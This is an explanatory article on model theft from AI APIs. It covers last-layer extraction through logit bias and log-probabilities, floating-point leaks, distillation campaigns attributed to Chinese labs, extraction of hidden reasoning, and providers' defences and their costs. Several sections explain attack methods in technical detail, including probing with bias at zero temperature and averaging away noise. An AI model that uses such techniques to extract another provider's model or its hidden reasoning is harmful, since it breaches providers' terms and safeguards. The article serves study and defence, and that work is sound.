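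The last layer is a small part of a large model. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, it has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 262 million parameters, 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen layer and left open whether such theft adds to the threat from distillation, in which an attacker trains a model on another's outputs. The model's width may be more useful to a competitor, because it often correlates with the total number of parameters, which OpenAI kept secret.

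An attacker can narrow down the unknown matrix G, but this takes many more logit vectors and much more computation. Just before the last layer, most language models normalise the hidden vector, scaling it to a standard length. All such vectors lie on a sphere, which W stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. Fitting that ellipse to the logits reveals the stretching and leaves only a rotation (or reflection) unknown. The number of logit vectors needed grows with the square of the width, and the computation grows with the sixth power of the width.

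Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, fitted the ellipse of a model with one million parameters. At September 2025 prices, they estimated that the queries alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they estimated over $16 million in queries and thousands of years of computation, though they described the time as a rough extrapolation. Because the ellipse of a large model is so hard to extract, they suggest that a provider could give it to a trusted third party, which could then check whether a disputed set of log-probabilities came from the provider's model.

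### Closing the leak, and what it costs

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI's customers noticed in early March 2024. In the developer forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one reported that logit bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, customers could now see log-probabilities for 20 tokens instead of five.

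This change stopped the original attack but not a slower one that needs no log-probabilities. The attacker sets the temperature to zero, so the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, and raises the bias on token i until the model outputs it instead of R. The bias at which the output switches equals the gap between the two logits. An improved version that tests many tokens at once needed 3.7 queries per logit on average, compared with a quarter of a query for the original attack.

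Removing logit bias would stop both attacks, but customers would lose a useful control. A list of banned tokens would preserve some of that control without revealing logits. A limit on biased queries per prompt would be hard to enforce because an attacker can spread them over many accounts. To detect this, the provider would have to pool records of all its customers' queries, which would create a privacy risk.

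A provider can also disguise the model. Carlini and colleagues added extra dimensions filled with faint random noise to the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, which made its width look like 1,024. A provider can instead add noise to the logits, but this can make the answers worse, and a careless design offers little protection. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, found that an attacker could remove fresh random noise by repeating each prompt about 40 times and averaging the answers. Using the same noise for every prompt also fails, since it adds at most one dimension. They propose using a secret key to derive the noise from the model's hidden vector, so that it stays the same when an attacker repeats a prompt but differs between prompts. Before adding it, they reshape the logits to help keep the tokens in their original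 order. This version resisted every attack they tried and kept output quality high.

Boyle and colleagues report that by July 2026 the queries used in the 2024 attack no longer worked on major models. However, OpenAI's help pages still document logit bias, and some commercial APIs still return log-probabilities, both of which the attack used.

### A leak that helps customers

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same leak but argued that providers might choose to keep it, because it lets customers check what they are buying.

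Their argument rests on the subspace that contains a model's logits, which depends on the last layer and is very unlikely to be the same for two different models. In their test, an output from one saved stage of a small Pythia model's training fitted that stage's subspace but not those of the stages just before and after. A customer who records a model's subspace can detect a later change. If the logits for a prompt change but the subspace stays the same, the provider may have altered a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. The same test could expose a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence, although slight retraining would defeat the test.

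The researchers also estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo from nearly 6,000 outputs collected in February 2024. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Because developers often choose powers of two, the researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that faulty outputs had inflated the count. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they suggested a similar number for gpt-3.5-turbo, or more if it used only some of its parameters for each token. The evidence for 4,096 is weak because the guess requires several hundred faulty outputs, which nobody identified.

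Finlayson and colleagues are right that a competitor can't rebuild a model just from knowing its width or subspace. But the audit needs the same full set of logits as the theft, so OpenAI's March 2024 change made both more expensive.

### What else logits reveal

In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format of a model's logits from the 20 log-probabilities in a single answer. They searched for a constant that, when added to all 20, gave numbers that a particular format can represent exactly. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a less precise 16-bit format.

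Logits also contain information about the prompt that the answer leaves out. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three open models pictures of simple coloured shapes and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue cylinder. They trained simple classifiers to infer other details from the logits for the first word of the answer. The logits for "yes" and "no" alone revealed almost nothing about the object's colour. With roughly 70 to 80 logits, the classifiers identified the colour correctly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 12% by chance, and did almost as well as classifiers with access to the model's internal state.

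The researchers also simulated an API that returns only the top 20 logits, the number they say Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose. Accuracy on colour fell to between 36% and 56%. Some questions had mentioned the colour, but the classifiers could also infer details that the question left out, such as the object's size. They could infer much less about other objects in the picture. A customer who supplies the picture already knows what is in it, so the leak matters most when someone else can see the logits. The researchers did not attack a commercial API.

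The 2024 attacks recovered the gaps between logits but not their absolute values, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows how to recover the absolute values from rounding errors, even when the API returns only tokens. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the spacing between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. Logits of 30 and 28, for example, give the same probabilities as logits of 29.875 and 27.875. But a carefully chosen bias can push the first pair up to 32, where rounding produces a tie, while the second pair stays just below 32 and remains distinguishable, so the model outputs a different token in each case.

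Under stated assumptions about the arithmetic, the method recovers two logits exactly in at most 52 queries. Chen and Gong used token choices alone to extract the last layer of a small open model, again up to an unknown matrix G. They did not test a commercial model. A simple remedy is for the provider to subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. This hides the logits' absolute values but not the differences between them.

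### Beyond the last layer

No published attack has recovered more than the last layer of a production language model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to earlier layers, because those layers are not linear. Later research has made progress on individual components, mostly by assuming the attacker has access that an API does not provide.

Shi and Fu isolated feed-forward blocks, which process each token's vector separately, from the open models Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They fed vectors directly into a block, read its output, and built copies with a typical error below 1% when the arithmetic was precise enough. An API customer can't choose those vectors or see the block's output, and Shi and Fu wrote in August 2026 that working out the output from the model's final answer "remains unsolved". Hasan and Vassilev used 8,193 queries to recover the approximate directions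 of a block's weights in small image classifiers, in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026). They needed the same direct access, which an outsider might get if a company ran parts of a model as separate services.

Work on attention is at an earlier stage. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) claims the first guarantees that queries can recover the parameters of a single attention layer. Attacks on complete networks have also stayed far below the scale of a language model. The label-only attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* succeeded on ReLU networks with four and six hidden layers, each 16 units wide, while ada, the narrowest of the OpenAI models attacked in 2024, had a width of 1,024.

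## Copying capabilities by distillation, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 attack recovered one layer of a model, but a competitor usually wants the model's capabilities, and can copy many of them without recovering any parameters. It does this by distillation, using the target model as the teacher and its own model as the student. The competitor writes prompts that call for the skills it wants, collects the teacher's answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student on the rest. The text of the answers is enough, just as labels alone were enough to copy a classifier.

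Training lowers the student's loss on the teacher's answers, as it would on any other text. A token the student gives a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30 to the loss. If training raises that probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22.

In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) distinguished using a teacher to generate synthetic training data from the technique that Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech models. In the older technique, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible outputs. Providers of commercial language models rarely reveal these probabilities.

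A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Such grades can be used in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a task many times and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (ICLR 2020), Krishna and colleagues studied an early form of this copying. The targets were language services built by fine-tuning BERT, a public model from Google. The copier also started from a similar public model, so it only had to learn what the provider's fine-tuning had added. With a few hundred dollars' worth of queries, many of them meaningless strings of words, the researchers trained copies that performed only slightly worse than the originals. Companies that distil large models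 today similarly start from a capable model they already own.

### What a student learns

Distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run, but according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Reuters gives the example of researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who in November 2024 selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated these answers with a cheaper OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They could then reuse the answers without paying OpenAI again.

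Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. Whoever copies a model chooses which of its answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. They could also add safeguards of their own, so if the copy has none, that is partly their choice.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Academics also distil commercial models, and Toner testified that people in the field largely accept this as long as the researchers are not trying to build a commercial rival.

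### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic made more detailed accusations later that month, attributing over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns focused on coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning.

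In a letter to two US senators on 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign and blamed operators linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI lab, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. A higher figure followed in September. ClawBeat's brief news summary *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives 151 million exchanges for an Alibaba campaign, which may overlap with the one in the June letter.

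By then, the US government was making similar accusations. In April, a White House memo described campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

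### Why detection has to link accounts

Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. The June figures average about 1,150, or roughly 26 a day over 45 days. A programmer who works with an AI assistant could easily send that many, so a per-account limit low enough to stop the copiers would also stop ordinary customers. Some accounts were probably much busier than average, but Anthropic saw signs that DeepSeek was spreading its traffic across accounts, partly to avoid detection.

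The prompts can look harmless too. One of Anthropic's examples, which any customer might write, asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Investigators therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, related internet addresses, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the copiers bought it from proxy services, which resell access through large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security,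 a law and policy journal. OpenAI now bans whole networks at once, removing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

A single provider still sees only its own traffic. The three agencies describe copiers who switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them, and they recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare records. Even comparing records would miss some copying. ClawBeat's summary mentions labs that bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, which requires no account.

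### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Providers often hide this text from customers or show only a summary. OpenAI calls it protected reasoning and explains in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it can contain information withheld from the final answer and can help others reproduce the model's capabilities. A student model that sees the reasoning can learn the steps to a correct answer instead of having to find them itself.

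OpenAI tested how much access to a teacher model's exact reasoning helps distillation. It trained copies of the same student model either on that reasoning or on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, 新智元 reports. Their advantage remained after a little reinforcement learning, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). The result supports hiding the reasoning, but a copier can still distill a model from the summaries and answers.

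Copiers had tried to obtain models' reasoning before. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which yields a plausible reconstruction but not necessarily the original working. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's own reasoning. In August 2026, researchers reported that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning. On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign with the same aim, which dated back to at least the first week of July. The operators had extracted the protected reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

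OpenAI linked a core part of this activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence publicly for the link.

### Defences and their costs

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced new protections for Claude's reasoning in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). It said early evidence suggested that distillers harvested about 90 to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same reduction.

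Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%, but a customer whose legitimate request is blocked may still have to pay for it, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). If the rate applies to individual requests, a developer who sends a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 blocked.

OpenAI tested its defences internally by having six AI models try to extract protected reasoning. O'Shei, a software developer, reports that their success rate in recovering reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's API now discards the stored reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message, and classifiers check for leaked reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see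 them. When a model works alone on a long task, its reasoning is often the first sign that something has gone wrong, and a developer who can't read it may not notice until the damage is done.

Neither company's figures show whether the defences make rival models worse. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and a copier that gives up on hidden reasoning can still collect ordinary answers. The remaining data may also be enough to train a rival model. One per cent of 28.8 million exchanges is 288,000, nearly twice the number that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February and far more than the 10,750 examples in the Shanghai project. OpenAI's test can include only attacks that its attackers know or discover, and the summer's campaign used a technique that OpenAI described as novel.

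The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. This avoids alerting the distillers, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would also receive worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic makes its interventions against distillation visible to the user, but in June 2026 it announced silent interventions for Claude Fable 5 to hinder people who use the model to develop competing models. It estimated that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) believed that this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

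### Breach of contract or theft

OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. Breaking these terms is a breach of contract, but Reuters reports that distillation itself is not illegal. Google calls distillation theft of intellectual property, and US officials told Chinese regulators at a July meeting in Chengdu that some of the activity could amount to such theft.

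To prove theft, a provider would have to show that the copier took something the law protects, such as a trade secret. That is hard to argue for an ordinary answer, because the provider sold it to a customer. The argument is stronger for hidden reasoning, which the provider deliberately withholds. Some of the alleged conduct, such as the use of stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys mentioned in ClawBeat's summary, could also be unlawful whatever the copier did with the outputs. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation in June 2026. OpenAI has since called for legislation and stricter controls.

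China's commerce ministry called the September advisory groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*) pointed out that the ministry had not answered the specific allegations, and neither had the companies, as far as was publicly known. In Chengdu, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but had made no concrete commitments.

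The charge of a double standard has some basis. American developers also build products on Chinese models, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But those models were released openly for others to use. Claude's terms forbid what Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies of doing, and the alleged fake accounts suggest that the operators knew it was forbidden.

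### How much distillation explains

The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The American companies have a stake in the dispute because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported.

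The advisory infers the central role of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a large campaign can still contribute little to the finished model. The lists of distilled models are also puzzling. The agencies list models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1's first release, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free.

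Account logs are good evidence of who asked for what. They contain the prompts, answers, times and payment details, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched them to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Logs can also suggest a purpose. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, and the timing of the campaign fitted the company's published product plans.

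The provider's logs end when an answer leaves its servers, so they can't show whether a developer trained on the answer, how much other data it used or how good its model would have been otherwise. Not every exchange is a training example, since the agencies say MiniMax also used Claude for everyday programming. Reuters found more direct evidence of training when it reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, some of which describe using outputs from American models to train particular models. To measure how much distillation contributed to a rival's leading model, an investigator would need the developer's training records and ideally a second version of the model trained without the American answers.
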